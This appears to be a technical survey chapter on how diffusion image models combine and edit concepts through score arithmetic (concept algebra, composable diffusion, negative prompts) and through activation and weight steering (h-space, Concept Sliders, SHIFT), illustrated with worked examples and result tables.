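A prompt for a diffusion model corresponds to a field of scores, one at each noisy image, rather than to a single vector like an ideal word. Wang and colleagues' method, concept algebra, applies a kind of vector arithmetic to these scores. At each noisy image, it finds the part of the score that belongs to one concept, such as artistic style, and replaces only that part.

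### Prompts as distributions over concepts

Someone who writes a caption first notices certain things about the image, such as who is in it and in what style, and then puts them into words. A caption therefore settles some concepts and leaves others open. "A woman" settles the sex of the person in the picture, while "a person" does not. "A nurse" doesn't mention the background but makes a hospital likely. For this reason, Wang and colleagues treat a prompt as a probability distribution Q over the values of concepts. If z is the value of the concept to edit and w stands for everything else the prompt describes, the images x that fit the prompt have the density

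p(x | Q) = Σ p(x | z, w) Q(z, w),

where the sum runs over all values of z and w.

A distribution can represent more than a list of values can. Stable Diffusion almost always draws a man for "a portrait of a mathematician", so the probability of "male" is near 1 for this prompt, even though it doesn't mention sex. Averaging vectors can also produce distributions that correspond to no English prompt.

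Suppose the two concepts are independent in the prompt, so that Q(z, w) = Q₁(z) Q₂(w). Wang and colleagues call a representation of prompts arithmetically composable if, for every such Q,

Rep(Q) = Rep₁(Q₁) + Rep₂(Q₂),

and each term stays in a fixed subspace of its own. This extends additive linearity from single values, such as "red", to distributions over values.

### Why scores add

The representation that Wang and colleagues choose is the score itself, s[Q](x) = ∇ log p(x | Q). It is composable for two concepts if they meet a condition called causal separability. Informally, one must be able to generate the part of the image that shows the style without knowing the subject, generate the part that shows the subject without knowing the style, and then combine the two. Formally, some smooth, invertible function splits every image x into parts x₁, x₂ and x₃ such that

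p(x₁, x₂, x₃ | z, w) = p(x₁ | z) p(x₂ | w) p(x₃).

The proof that scores then add takes four steps.

1. Going from the parts back to the whole image multiplies the density by a factor J(x), which accounts for how the function stretches space and does not depend on the concepts. So p(x | z, w) = p(x₁ | z) p(x₂ | w) p(x₃) J(x).
2. Averaging over a prompt with independent concepts keeps the product form, because each sum involves only one factor: p(x | Q) = [Σ p(x₁ | z) Q₁(z)] [Σ p(x₂ | w) Q₂(w)] p(x₃) J(x).
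3. The logarithm turns this product into a sum.
4. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so s[Q](x) = s₁[Q₁](x) + s₂[Q₂](x) + s₀(x).

The last term is the same for every prompt, so subtracting the score of any fixed baseline prompt removes it, which completes the proof. Like the theorem for caption embeddings, this proof turns a product of probabilities into a sum of vectors.

If style and subject are separable, changing "Cubist" to "Baroque" at a given noisy image shifts the score by the same vector for a mathematician as for a dog, but that vector can differ between noisy images. The proof gives each concept a subspace at each noisy image, which is a weaker claim than a single "Baroque" direction for the whole model. The proof applies to the true scores, which Wang and colleagues assume the network has learned. They attribute the structure to probability theory rather than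 to any particular architecture.

### Replacing one part of the score

To make an edit, one needs an original prompt, a new prompt that has the desired value of the concept, and a set of prompts that differ only in that concept, such as "a man" and "a woman". The sampler then does the following at each denoising step:

1. It runs the network on every prompt in the set and subtracts the score of the first from the scores of the others.
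2. It takes the span of these differences as the concept subspace and computes P, the projection onto that subspace.
3. It replaces the original prompt's score inside the subspace and keeps it outside: s(edited) = (I − P) s(original) + P s(new), where I leaves a vector unchanged.
4. It applies classifier-free guidance to the result and removes a little noise.

In practice the sampler does this with noise estimates, which are proportional to the scores.

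In two dimensions, let the concept direction be (1, 0), the original score (0.2, 0.9) and the new score (0.8, −0.3). The edit takes the first entry from the new score and the second from the original, which gives (0.8, 0.9). Adding the two scores instead gives (1.0, 0.6). The first entry is then too large because it still includes the original 0.2, and the second is 0.6 when it should have stayed at 0.9.

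Concept algebra is most accurate when the subspaces of different concepts are close to orthogonal, which causal separability does not guarantee. In the example, everything except the concept varies along (0, 1), at right angles to the concept direction, so the projection is exact. Suppose the other concepts instead move the score along (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt that changes the concept by (1, 0) and the content by half a unit, or (0.3, 0.4), then moves the score by (1.3, 0.4), and the projection transfers 1.3 units along the concept direction instead of 1. This error vanishes if the new prompt has the same content as the original, but then one could simply use the new prompt.

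### How many prompts a concept needs

As with embeddings, a concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 dimensions at each noisy image, because the differences between L scores span no more than that. A prompt that leaves the value open adds no new dimension, because its score is a weighted average of the same L scores. The weights are the probabilities of the values given the noisy image. For example, if a noisy portrait is 90% likely to become a man under the prompt "a person", then

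s(person) = 0.9 s(man) + 0.1 s(woman).

Two prompts are therefore enough for a concept with two values. Style has many more values, but Wang and colleagues prove that fewer dimensions are enough when a concept is made up of simpler ones, such as colour, brushwork and texture, that affect separate aspects of the image. The number of dimensions is then at most the sum of those needed for each simpler concept. For example, three attributes with four values each define 64 styles but need at most 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 dimensions. In their experiments, they used 28 style prompts, from Art Deco to the Dutch Golden Age, and kept only the leading directions of the differences.

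### Adding and subtracting whole prompts

Plain addition of scores goes back to earlier work on composable diffusion. To generate an image with several concepts at once, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, gave each concept its own prompt and combined the noise estimates:

ε(combined) = ε(no prompt) + Σ wᵢ [ε(conceptᵢ) − ε(no prompt)].

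With a single concept, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The justification is Bayes' rule. If the concepts are independent given the image, then

p(x | c₁, c₂) ∝ p(x) × [p(x | c₁) / p(x)] × [p(x | c₂) / p(x)],

and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives the formula with weights of 1. On CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with simple coloured objects, the method was 24% more accurate than the best alternative at placing three objects in given positions.

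When causal separability holds and the two concepts are independent in the training data, adding the scores is as correct as projecting, because each bracket changes only its own concept's part of the score. But style and subject are rarely independent in real collections. Few Baroque paintings show a power station, for example, so the prompt "Baroque painting" also pulls the image towards the usual Baroque subjects. Projection removes the part of this pull that lies outside the style subspace, whereas addition keeps all of it.

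Negative prompts subtract the score of an unwanted concept. In the numerical example, subtracting the second score from the first gives (0.2, 0.9) − (0.8, −0.3) = (−0.6, 1.2), which again changes an entry that should have stayed the same. When Wang and colleagues used "male" as a negative prompt for "a portrait of a king", the results still looked male, but concept algebra with the prompt "female" succeeded.

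*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) identifies a more basic error in plain subtraction. The correct target is the probability that the unwanted concept c is absent, 1 − p(c | x), and its log-gradient is

−[p(c | x) / (1 − p(c | x))] ∇ log p(c | x).

Negative prompting replaces the factor in brackets with a constant. The correct factor is 9 when the image is 90% likely to contain the concept and about 0.11 when it is 10% likely, so a constant is too weak when the concept is emerging and too strong once it is gone.

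*Perp-Neg*, the method in *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (2023), is closer to concept algebra. It subtracts only the part of the negative guidance that is perpendicular to the main prompt's guidance. If the main guidance is (0, 1) and the negative guidance is (0.8, 0.6), plain subtraction gives (−0.8, 0.4), which weakens the main prompt, while Perp-Neg gives (−0.8, 1), which does not. Perp-Neg still does not confine the change to one concept, since the subtracted part may mix several.

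### Mathematicians, nurses and a toy

To get a mixture of male and female mathematicians, Wang and colleagues used the prompts "a man" and "a woman" to define a sex subspace. Within this subspace, they replaced the score for the mathematician prompt with the score for "a person". The edited model generated both men and women. A second edit changed the style of the portraits to Fauvism.

For a portrait of a nurse, inserting the average of the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" produced androgynous figures. A one-dimensional example suggests why averaging the scores differs from mixing the two distributions. Suppose that male and female images form two bell curves on a line, centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 1. An equal mixture has two peaks, and a sampler ends up near one or the other. But the scores of the two curves are −(x + 3) and −(x − 3), and their average is −x, the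 score of a single bell curve centred at 0. Averaging with fixed weights therefore favours images that are plausible under both prompts. The score for the prompt "a person" is also a weighted average, but its weights shift towards whichever sex is emerging in the image.

In the example with the toy, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a few photographs of one toy, deliberately training it too long so that it confused the toy with its background. When prompted for the toy in front of the Eiffel Tower, the model tended to draw carpet. To separate the toy from the background, they compared the scores for "a toy" and "a soccer ball" and marked the region of the image where these differed noticeably. This region is the "subspace", and projecting onto it means applying a mask. Inside the region they used the fine-tuned model's score for the toy, and outside it they used the original model's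 score for a toy in front of the Eiffel Tower. For the last 6% of the steps, they used the fine-tuned score everywhere.

### A test on unusual pictures

The main experiment paired each of seven styles with each of seven subjects that rarely go with them, such as a nuclear power plant as a Baroque painting or a jazz concert as Gothic stained glass. Ten people compared the results for all 49 pairs. They saw one image from each of three methods, in random order, next to images showing the desired style and subject. They ranked the three images by how well they matched both the style and the subject, and could also reject all three.

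| Preferred method | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| Concept algebra | 47.6% |
| Composition (adding scores) | 16.4% |
| Direct prompting | 16.2% |
| All bad | 19.8% |

Concept algebra won about 59% of the time, excluding cases where every image was bad. The reported standard errors of around two percentage points are consistent with treating all 490 judgements as independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger because all ten raters judged the same pairs, but the lead is too wide for this to reverse the result.

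A more serious limitation is that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of projection. For style edits, Wang and colleagues used only the original prompt during the first 20% of the steps to preserve the content. They ran composition with Liu and colleagues' software and don't mention using a similar schedule. The early steps fix much of an image's layout, so part of concept algebra's advantage may come from the schedule.

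### Where the premises fail

The visual signs of sex differ between species, such as antlers in deer, so no part of an image shows "male" independently of the species. Wang and colleagues tested this case by estimating a sex direction from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" and using it to insert the score of "a man" into a portrait of a nurse. The nurse's sex did not change, as the theory predicts. However, this is one example, and the score difference between the two deer prompts may mean little when computed on a noisy image that is turning into a nurse.

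The prompts that define the subspace can also differ in more than the intended concept. "A man" and "a woman" may produce different clothes, ages or settings. In the two-dimensional example, suppose such a side effect changes the estimated direction from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5). The new score minus the original is (0.6, −1.2), which is orthogonal to (1, 0.5), so the edit now has no effect. Wang and colleagues think suitable prompts are usually not too hard to find, and their pictures support this for simple concepts such as dog versus cat. They did not measure how much their prompts changed other concepts.

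The concepts must also be separable at every noise level, because the sampler works on noisy images, and separability in clean images doesn't ensure this. For example, an image might have two pixels with values a + b and b, where a depends on the style and b on the subject. In a clean image, the second pixel gives b, and subtracting it from the first gives a. In a noisy image, overestimating b tends to mean underestimating a, because the first pixel constrains their sum. The style and the subject therefore become dependent given the noisy image. In *CFGComposer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a diffusion model that generates gestures from speech and text. They write the exact score for two conditions as the usual sum plus an interaction term. To estimate this term, they train another model on both conditions together and subtract the sum from its output.

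Noise also makes adding two models' scores an unreliable way to multiply their distributions. Suppose each of two models generates numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of the curves has variance 1/2. After noise of variance 1 is added, the product has variance 3/2, so the correct score at x = 3 is −3 / 1.5 = −2. But each model's own curve has variance 2 after the noise and a score of −1.5 at the same point, so the sum is −3. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, showed that this mismatch can ruin the samples even when every individual score is right. They proposed extra sampling steps at each noise level, so that the image settles into the distribution given by the summed scores before the noise decreases further. At zero noise, this distribution is the correct product. *CMAD* (2026) likewise calls the sum "only a crude approximation"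 of the score that standard denoising needs.

### When adding scores composes correctly

*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) begins by defining what counts as successfully combining models. Suppose that one model generates pictures of a particular dog and another generates oil paintings. A combined distribution is a projective composition if its subjects are distributed as in the first model and its styles as in the second. It can contain pictures that neither model would produce alone, such as an oil painting of that dog.

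To combine the models, one adds score differences to the score of a background distribution b:

s = s_b + Σ (sᵢ − s_b).

Bradley and colleagues prove that this works with standard denoising if the pixels fall into separate regions, one for each concept, plus a remainder. Each concept's distribution may differ from the background only in its own region, and the regions must be independent. Diffusion preserves this structure because it adds noise to each pixel independently. The result also holds if the separate regions appear only after a rotation or reflection of the whole image space, since the noise has the same distribution in every direction.

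A style affects nearly every pixel, so it needs a more general result. If some smooth, invertible function of the image separates the features, the same formula still gives the correct distribution of clean images, even if nobody knows the function. But denoising is no longer guaranteed to reach that distribution. The condition closely parallels causal separability, which also allows any smooth, invertible function. Bradley and colleagues support the idea that separable concepts combine by addition. They also show why the premise about noise levels is demanding: it holds automatically when the separating function is a rotation or reflection, but not in general.

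An experiment by Bradley and colleagues illustrates the difference. They trained a model on images with one coloured square each, then added the scores for two colours. Red plus blue gave a red square and a blue square, but red plus yellow gave only a yellow one. In pixel values, red (1, 0, 0) is orthogonal to blue (0, 0, 1) but not to yellow (1, 1, 0). A linear change of coordinates would make red and yellow orthogonal, so a correct composition exists for clean images, but the sampler didn't produce it. In a similar experiment with coloured CLEVR objects, a more elaborate sampler also failed, so extra sampling steps don't always solve the problem.

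The theory also corrects the choice of background in composable diffusion, where Liu and colleagues subtract the score of the model without a prompt. Bradley and colleagues combined models that each place one object at a fixed position. With an empty scene as the background, the combination produced several objects, although quality fell with more objects. With the unconditional distribution, which contains one object at a random position, it often produced none. A toy calculation shows how this happens. Suppose each of n concepts sets a different entry of a list to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. The most likely combined list has 1 in every entry with the empty background, but only 1/n with the unconditional one. The unconditional distribution worked better when the training scenes were cluttered, because adding or removing one object then hardly changes the scene. Ordinary photographs are often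 cluttered, which may be why composable diffusion works as well as it does in practice.

The theory is only a guide for text-to-image models. With the generator SDXL, adding "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" worked, but adding "photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse" gave strange results, as one would expect when two prompts specify different main subjects.

### What trained models do

These theorems concern exact scores, but a trained network can violate the independence they require even if the concepts are independent in reality. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained diffusion models on handwritten digits in different colours. They requested each combination either by giving the digit and colour in a joint prompt or by adding the scores for the digit and the colour. The table shows how often classifiers found both attributes correct.

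| Combinations in the training data | Joint prompt | Added scores |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally often | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All, unequally often | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Only some | 33.14% | 7.40% |

The models evidently learned the correlations between digit and colour in their training data. They had seen all the combinations in the second row and produced them almost perfectly from a joint prompt, so the errors in that row come from the addition.

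Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, found the opposite pattern with pairs of digits placed side by side. On eight pairs missing from the training data, with 300 images each, their diffusion model made 323 errors with joint prompts and 171 with added scores. Their flow-matching model made 158 and 99. A likely reason for the different result is that the left and right digits occupy different pixels, a case where adding scores provably works, while a digit and its colour share pixels. The experiments also differ in other ways, including which combinations were in the training data.

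Adding scores took three runs of the network at each step instead of two. But adding them for only the first 15% of the steps, and using the joint prompt afterwards, raised the diffusion model's accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, most of the full gain. Diffusion evidently determines what goes where early on. In flow matching, adding scores helped most slightly later.

A single network can also learn to keep concepts separate without anyone adding scores. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, proves that a model composes its conditions projectively in separate regions exactly when its scores are local, meaning that the score at each pixel depends only on the pixels in its region and that region's condition. Bradley trained models on CLEVR scenes with one to three objects and tested them on scenes with more. A model that received the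 positions of all objects on a grid could generate up to seven, and its scores were local. A model that received the position of only one object per training image could generate two, and its scores depended on distant conditions. Building locality into the network raised the second model's limit from two to nine with the same training data. Because this experiment changed locality directly, it gives much stronger evidence than a correlation would that separate scores help a model generalise.

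SDXL is far from this ideal. When a prompt assigned three animals to different parts of the picture, removing a word had nearly the same effect on the score at different positions, and the model rarely placed all three correctly. Bradley also looked for separation in SDXL's internal activations, using 24 prompts for animals, art styles, foods and accessories. Each prompt shifted the activations from their values without a prompt. The shifts for two concepts of the same kind had an average cosine similarity of 0.41 to 0.47, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 for concepts of different kinds. Complete separation would make the similarity between different kinds zero, though some of it may reflect only the presence of a prompt. The ratio of same-kind to different-kind similarity was 1.4 to 1.6 inside the network, 1.42 in pixels and 1.31 in the compressed image space. Concept algebra edits Stable Diffusion's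 scores, which are also in a compressed space, so its projection probably transfers some unwanted changes along with the concept.

Working with the activations could also reduce computation. At each denoising step, an edit of sex takes five runs of the network: with no prompt, the original prompt, the new prompt, "a man" and "a woman". An edit with 28 style prompts takes about 31 runs, while ordinary guidance takes two. Wang and colleagues call this computation a drawback and suggest looking for the same structure at the U-Net's narrowest layer, where an edit would take much less. Bradley found that different kinds of concept are most separate near that layer.

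## Adding a direction inside a model: steering as a test

A linear probe can read a concept from a network's activations even if the network never uses that information. Steering adds the concept's direction to the activations to test whether the network responds to it. If adding a "smile" vector makes generated faces smile, the later layers respond to that vector in the expected way.

Producing a smile by adding a vector doesn't show whether the network uses the same vector when it draws a smile unaided. For example, if the later layers depend only on the first coordinate of an activation, adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 3), although the two vectors are about 72 degrees apart. Adding a vector may also change much besides the intended concept. Steering experiments are therefore more informative when they measure side effects and compare the vector with others of the same length.

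### From GANs to the U-Net's bottleneck

Researchers first edited images this way in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator turns a random vector into a picture and trains against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) traces several ways of finding directions back to GANs. One group labelled generated faces with a classifier, fitted a linear boundary between categories such as old and young, and moved the input vector perpendicular to that boundary. Another group used the principal components of many such vectors as directions.

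A diffusion model has no compact input vector of this kind, because it starts from noise as large as the image. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) proposed using the activations at the U-Net's narrowest layer, the bottleneck, at every denoising step, and called these activations "h-space". In the face generator that Haas and colleagues studied, the bottleneck has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers per step, compared with 196,608 for the image.

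Kwon and colleagues add the vector in an unusual way. A denoising step without fresh randomness uses the estimated noise twice:

next noisy image = a′ × predicted clean image + b′ × estimated noise,

where the predicted clean image is (noisy image − b × estimated noise) / a. Suppose that a² = 0.50 at the current step and 0.52 at the next. Raising the noise estimate by one unit then lowers the first term by 0.72 and raises the second by 0.69, so the two changes nearly cancel. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by using the edited activations for the first term only. They also edit only during the early part of denoising, and *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) sets out the rest of the schedule: a middle stage without edits and a final stage that adds fresh noise. Haas and colleagues found that the asymmetric step amplifies edits but isn't necessary. They edited both terms, which takes one run of the network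 per step instead of two.

Kwon and colleagues list homogeneity, linearity, robustness and consistency across denoising steps as properties of h-space. This means that the same vector has the same effect on different images, its length sets the strength of the effect, and adding the vectors for two attributes changes both. They tested their method on generators of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits.

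These properties describe the effect of adding a vector. They don't establish additive linearity, because the activations of real smiling and unsmiling faces could still differ by a vector that varies from face to face. H-space also doesn't determine the whole image. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces, features such as gender switched but the backgrounds stayed. The U-Net's skip connections carry information from its early layers to its late ones, bypassing the bottleneck.

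### Finding directions, and what else they change

Kwon and colleagues found each vector by optimisation, using CLIP to compare the edited picture with a text description of the desired change. The resulting vector works, but it is weak evidence about how the model represents the attribute, because they optimised it only for its effect on the picture.

Haas and colleagues started from the activations instead. They generated many faces, recorded their bottleneck activations, and computed the principal components at each denoising step. Adding several of the leading components changed pose, smile, age or gender. Random vectors of the same length made only minor changes, and longer ones quickly degraded the picture, so the effect depends on direction. But the components were harder to interpret in models trained on churches and bedrooms. Faces in the training set are aligned, so the same position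 in the activations plays a similar role in every picture.

To find small local edits, Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output of the network changes with each entry of the activation. They looked for the directions in h-space that change the noise estimate fastest for one image. Some of these directions opened the eyes or raised the eyebrows, and they had similar effects on other faces. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, also derived directions separately for each noisy image, but applied them to the noisy image itself. Because the directions vary from image to image, the paths may be curved, which would need a different kind of steering.

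Haas and colleagues used a classifier to label generated faces for an attribute such as glasses, then took the difference between the mean h-space representations of the highest- and lowest-scoring faces. A few labelled faces were enough in h-space, while the same method applied to the starting noise needed more than 200.

These vectors had large side effects. Haas and colleagues edited 100 random faces, repeated this ten times, and used CLIP to measure the change in five attributes. They then removed from each vector its projection onto the span of the other four and measured again. For the glasses vector, the results were:

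| Change in CLIP's score | Glasses | Smile | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| After projection | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

The original glasses vector changed age and gender about twice as much as it changed glasses, presumably because glasses are more common among older men in the training photographs. The intended effect was the largest for only two of the five original vectors, but for all five after projection. Projection did not remove every side effect, however. It made the glasses vector orthogonal to the hat vector, yet the glasses vector's effect on hats more than doubled. Vectors that are orthogonal in one layer can still affect the same attribute after later layers process them. CLIP may also confuse some attributes.

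Probing results for h-space need the same caution. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that different artists' styles form separate clusters in h-space and stay separate as noise increases. This linear or near-linear separability does not show whether one fixed shift turns one artist's style into another's.

### Sliders: directions in the weights

One can also change a model's weights by a small, adjustable amount. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced this approach in *Concept Sliders* (2023). It relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix W frozen and trains a small addition to it:

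output = Wz + μBAz,

where z is the layer's input, B and A are thin matrices and μ is the slider's setting. If B is a single column b and A a single row a, the addition equals μ(a·z)b. The direction b is then fixed, but the distance moved depends on the input. For example, if a = (1, 0), the input (3, 4) moves three times as far as (1, 4). A slider is therefore a looser construction than a steering vector, and its success does not show that one constant shift would work.

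A slider can learn from prompts or from pictures. *FreeSliders* (2025) explains that training on prompts matches the adapted model's noise estimate to a combination of the frozen model's estimates for neutral, positive and negative prompts. The adapter thus learns to imitate an edit of the score. Training on pictures uses before-and-after pairs. The adapter must predict the noise in the "before" picture when its sign is negative and in the "after" picture when its sign is positive. The same method can transfer a direction from a GAN to a diffusion model.

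*CASL* (2026), a paper on steering with sparse dictionaries, trained rank-4 sliders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 1,000 iterations as a baseline. It switched them on only about halfway through denoising to preserve the image. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) applies the idea to a newer flow-matching model, where a positive or negative sign toggles the lights in a scene.

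In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) compared sliders with a method that starts from reading activations. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about an image while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer, was still generating it. The language model was given only the generator's activations. After 6 of 28 denoising steps, it answered more accurately than a slightly larger vision-language model that was given the blurry image decoded at that point.

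The reader could answer accurately using activations that have no effect on the picture, so Yamamoto and colleagues used it to steer the generator. They asked it questions such as "What medium is the image made in?" and trained a LoRA on the generator until the reader favoured "Pencil" over "Photography". The training signal came from block 20 of 24 at step 6, and an extra loss term kept the answers to general questions about the image stable. If the reader had relied on irrelevant activations, this training could have changed its answers without changing the pictures.

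A method can score well on such a test by replacing the whole scene, so Yamamoto and colleagues compared methods at equal amounts of image change. They measured the change with DreamSim, a learned metric of how different two images look. The table shows how often another AI model classified the picture as having the desired attribute, averaged over eight attributes such as watercolour, rain and golden-hour light.

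| Training signal | Change up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, decoded image | 16.4% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| Concept Sliders, pairs of prompts | 16.8% | 56.6% | 75.8% |
| Activation reader | 40.6% | 67.6% | 81.2% |

The reader's advantage is large for subtle edits and small for drastic ones. All three methods train a LoRA, so the comparison is evidence that the reader provides a better training signal, but it doesn't test any fixed direction.

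Yamamoto and colleagues also swapped the outputs of some of the generator's components between two generations, such as an oil painting and a watercolour. They ranked 1,375 components by their estimated effect on the reader's answer and swapped the top ones. Swapping four components changed the attribute in 56.2% of cases, compared with 7.5% for random components. Swapping 32 changed it in 86.3% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random components. These swaps use values that the model produced, whereas an added vector can push activations outside their normal range.

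### Steering a diffusion transformer through its text

A diffusion transformer lacks the U-Net's bottleneck, so it offers no obvious counterpart to h-space. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, steered the text side of Flux.1, a generator with 12 billion parameters. In 19 of its blocks, text and image have separate streams of vectors that exchange information through attention. The method has four steps:

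1. Write pairs of prompts with and without a concept, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". Konovalova and colleagues used 20 pairs for an object or style and 135 for nudity.
2. Run the model on each prompt for one denoising step and record the text vectors after each of the 19 blocks.
3. At each text position in each block, average the differences over the pairs and rescale the result to length 1.
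4. During generation, subtract a multiple of these vectors to suppress the concept, or add it to introduce the concept, and then restore each text vector's original length.

Steering after a block avoids an error that comes from correcting only the update the block adds to its incoming state. Suppose the incoming state is 2 without the concept and 5 with it, and the updates are 1 and 3, so the outputs are 3 and 8. Correcting only the update in the run without the concept gives 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves out the difference between the incoming states. Adding the difference between the outputs gives 3 + 5 = 8, which matches the output with the concept.

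The strength of the edit varies with the prompt. A gate measures the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the concept, and closes if the similarity is zero or less. A linear probe then raises the strength if the concept is still present in the activations. Konovalova and colleagues also shift a single vector that summarises the whole prompt. The full method therefore does more than add a constant, but they also tested it without the gate on the block vectors.

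Their main test used 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate images and counted the exposed body parts that a detector found. They measured side effects on 5,000 ordinary captions using FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better), and the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions.

| Flux.1, fast version | Detections | FID | CLIP score |
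|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 612 | 31.63 | 31.59 |
| Best of the other methods | 342 | 31.81 | 31.25 |
| SHIFT, with gate | 105 | 31.91 | 31.50 |
| SHIFT, without gate | 85 | 32.3 | 31.18 |

Suppression evidently doesn't depend on the gate, which mainly limits the damage to unrelated pictures. In another test, the vector for the cartoon dog Snoopy lowered the score for how well the pictures matched the name from 28.0 to 14.4, while the scores for five other subjects fell by at most 1.3. The vector also suppressed Snoopy when the prompt didn't include the name, as in "Charlie Brown's dog", so it doesn't merely cancel one word.

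But the edits also changed other parts of the picture. In a test on glasses, hats and smiles, the strongest setting reduced the share of pictures showing the target from about 85% to 49%. Outside the target region, DINOv2 similarity to the unsteered picture was only 0.54 at that setting, compared with 0.78 at the weakest. Average FID can stay stable despite such changes, because a different background may look just as realistic.

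The Snoopy experiment separates reading from influence. Linear probes distinguished prompts with and without Snoopy perfectly in all 19 blocks, though each test had only 16 held-out examples. Konovalova and colleagues then steered three groups of seven blocks each:

| Blocks steered | Match with "Snoopy" |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0 |
| First seven | 21.7 |
| Middle seven | 24.9 |
| Last seven | 26.2 |
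| All 19 | 18.7 |

Shifting only the summary vector already lowers the score to 26.5, so the last seven blocks probably contributed very little. Information about Snoopy was as easy to read in those blocks as in the first ones, but changing it there had little effect. The image stream may already contain the necessary information from the text by that point.

Timing matters in a similar way. The fast version of Flux.1 takes four denoising steps. Steering only the first two worked almost as well as steering all four, while steering only the last two had almost no effect. Vectors measured at the first step worked as well as vectors measured separately at each step. The directions do drift at later steps, but this does no harm because the text has little influence by then.

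Konovalova and colleagues also compared ways of estimating the direction, in a variant that steers the output of attention. At the same nominal strength, separate mean differences for each text position lowered the Snoopy score to 15.9, compared with 22.8 for one mean difference across all positions and 23.9 for probe weights. The separate vectors also changed pictures of other characters more, so part of their advantage may come from a stronger edit overall.

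Finally, a vector that suppresses a concept may not be specific to it. Konovalova and colleagues' directions for six categories of inappropriate content, such as hate, violence and self-harm, had cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.96 with one another, so suppressing "violence" is nearly the same edit as suppressing "hate". The model may represent something like general offensiveness, but the wording of the prompts could also contribute to the similarity. The researchers appended each category's name to the same 135 phrases, so every direction includes the general effect of adding a short unpleasant term to a sentence.

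### Learned directions for models without prompts

In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) steered models that generate images without a prompt. Their method requires labelled examples of the target but no retraining, and it works differently at high and low noise.

At high noise, they use a correction called noise alignment, which changes the predicted clean image directly. It treats the images of a class as a bell curve and calculates the best guess at the clean image on that assumption. It does the same for all images together and adds a multiple of the difference. In one dimension, suppose the class has mean 2 and variance 1, all images have mean 0 and variance 4, and the noise has variance 9. For a noisy value of 1, the guesses are

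2 + (1/10)(1 − 2) = 1.9 and 0 + (4/13)(1 − 0) ≈ 0.31.

The difference, about 1.59, pushes the image towards the class. As the noise grows, the correction approaches the difference between the two means, which is 2 here.

The method adds a learned vector to the activations at lower noise. Wang, Belkin and Wang find this vector by adding a little noise to labelled images, running the network once on each, and recording the activations in one block. They then fit a smooth, non-linear classifier that separates the target from everything else. They use the classifier's gradients to find the directions that most affect its output, give those directions more weight when measuring distances, refit the classifier, and repeat. The final vector combines the leading gradient directions, with signs chosen so that it points towards the target.

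In a simple case this gives probe weights, not a displacement. If both groups follow bell curves with covariance Σ, their means differ by δ, and the added noise has variance σ², the result is proportional to

(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix. In the earlier example with δ = (1, 0) and Σ = [2 1; 1 1], the best classifier had weights (1, −1). With noise of variance 1, the direction becomes (1, −0.5), and with more noise it approaches δ. Noise makes the correlation between the coordinates less useful, so the probe compensates for it less.

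The learned direction steered better than a difference of means in the one comparison that Wang, Belkin and Wang report. The target was the kuvasz, a large white dog. A classifier recognised the breed in 30.5% of pictures made with the learned direction and 6.2% of those made with the difference of means, which kept producing dogs standing in profile. A vector can therefore steer better even if it is not the better estimate of how real activations differ. One breed is too little evidence to rank the two estimators in general.

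The main tests used U-Nets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the full method produced the requested class 96.6% of the time, and the learned vectors alone did so 94.8% of the time. A method that uses the gradients of a ready-made classifier reached 77.1%, produced worse images, and took about 16 times as much computing time.

Adding the vector in the bottleneck gave 47.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.9% in the last block before it. The skip connections also carry an edit made in the earlier block, but they carry unedited information around the bottleneck, which works against an edit made there. So the bottleneck isn't the best layer for every model and concept, despite the favourable results for faces in h-space.

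The effect of timing also differed from that in *SHIFT*. Steering gave 24.2% accuracy when applied only in the first half of denoising and 90.2% when applied only in the second half. The two papers probably differ because Konovalova and colleagues changed the text, which matters most early in denoising, while Wang, Belkin and Wang changed features of the image itself.

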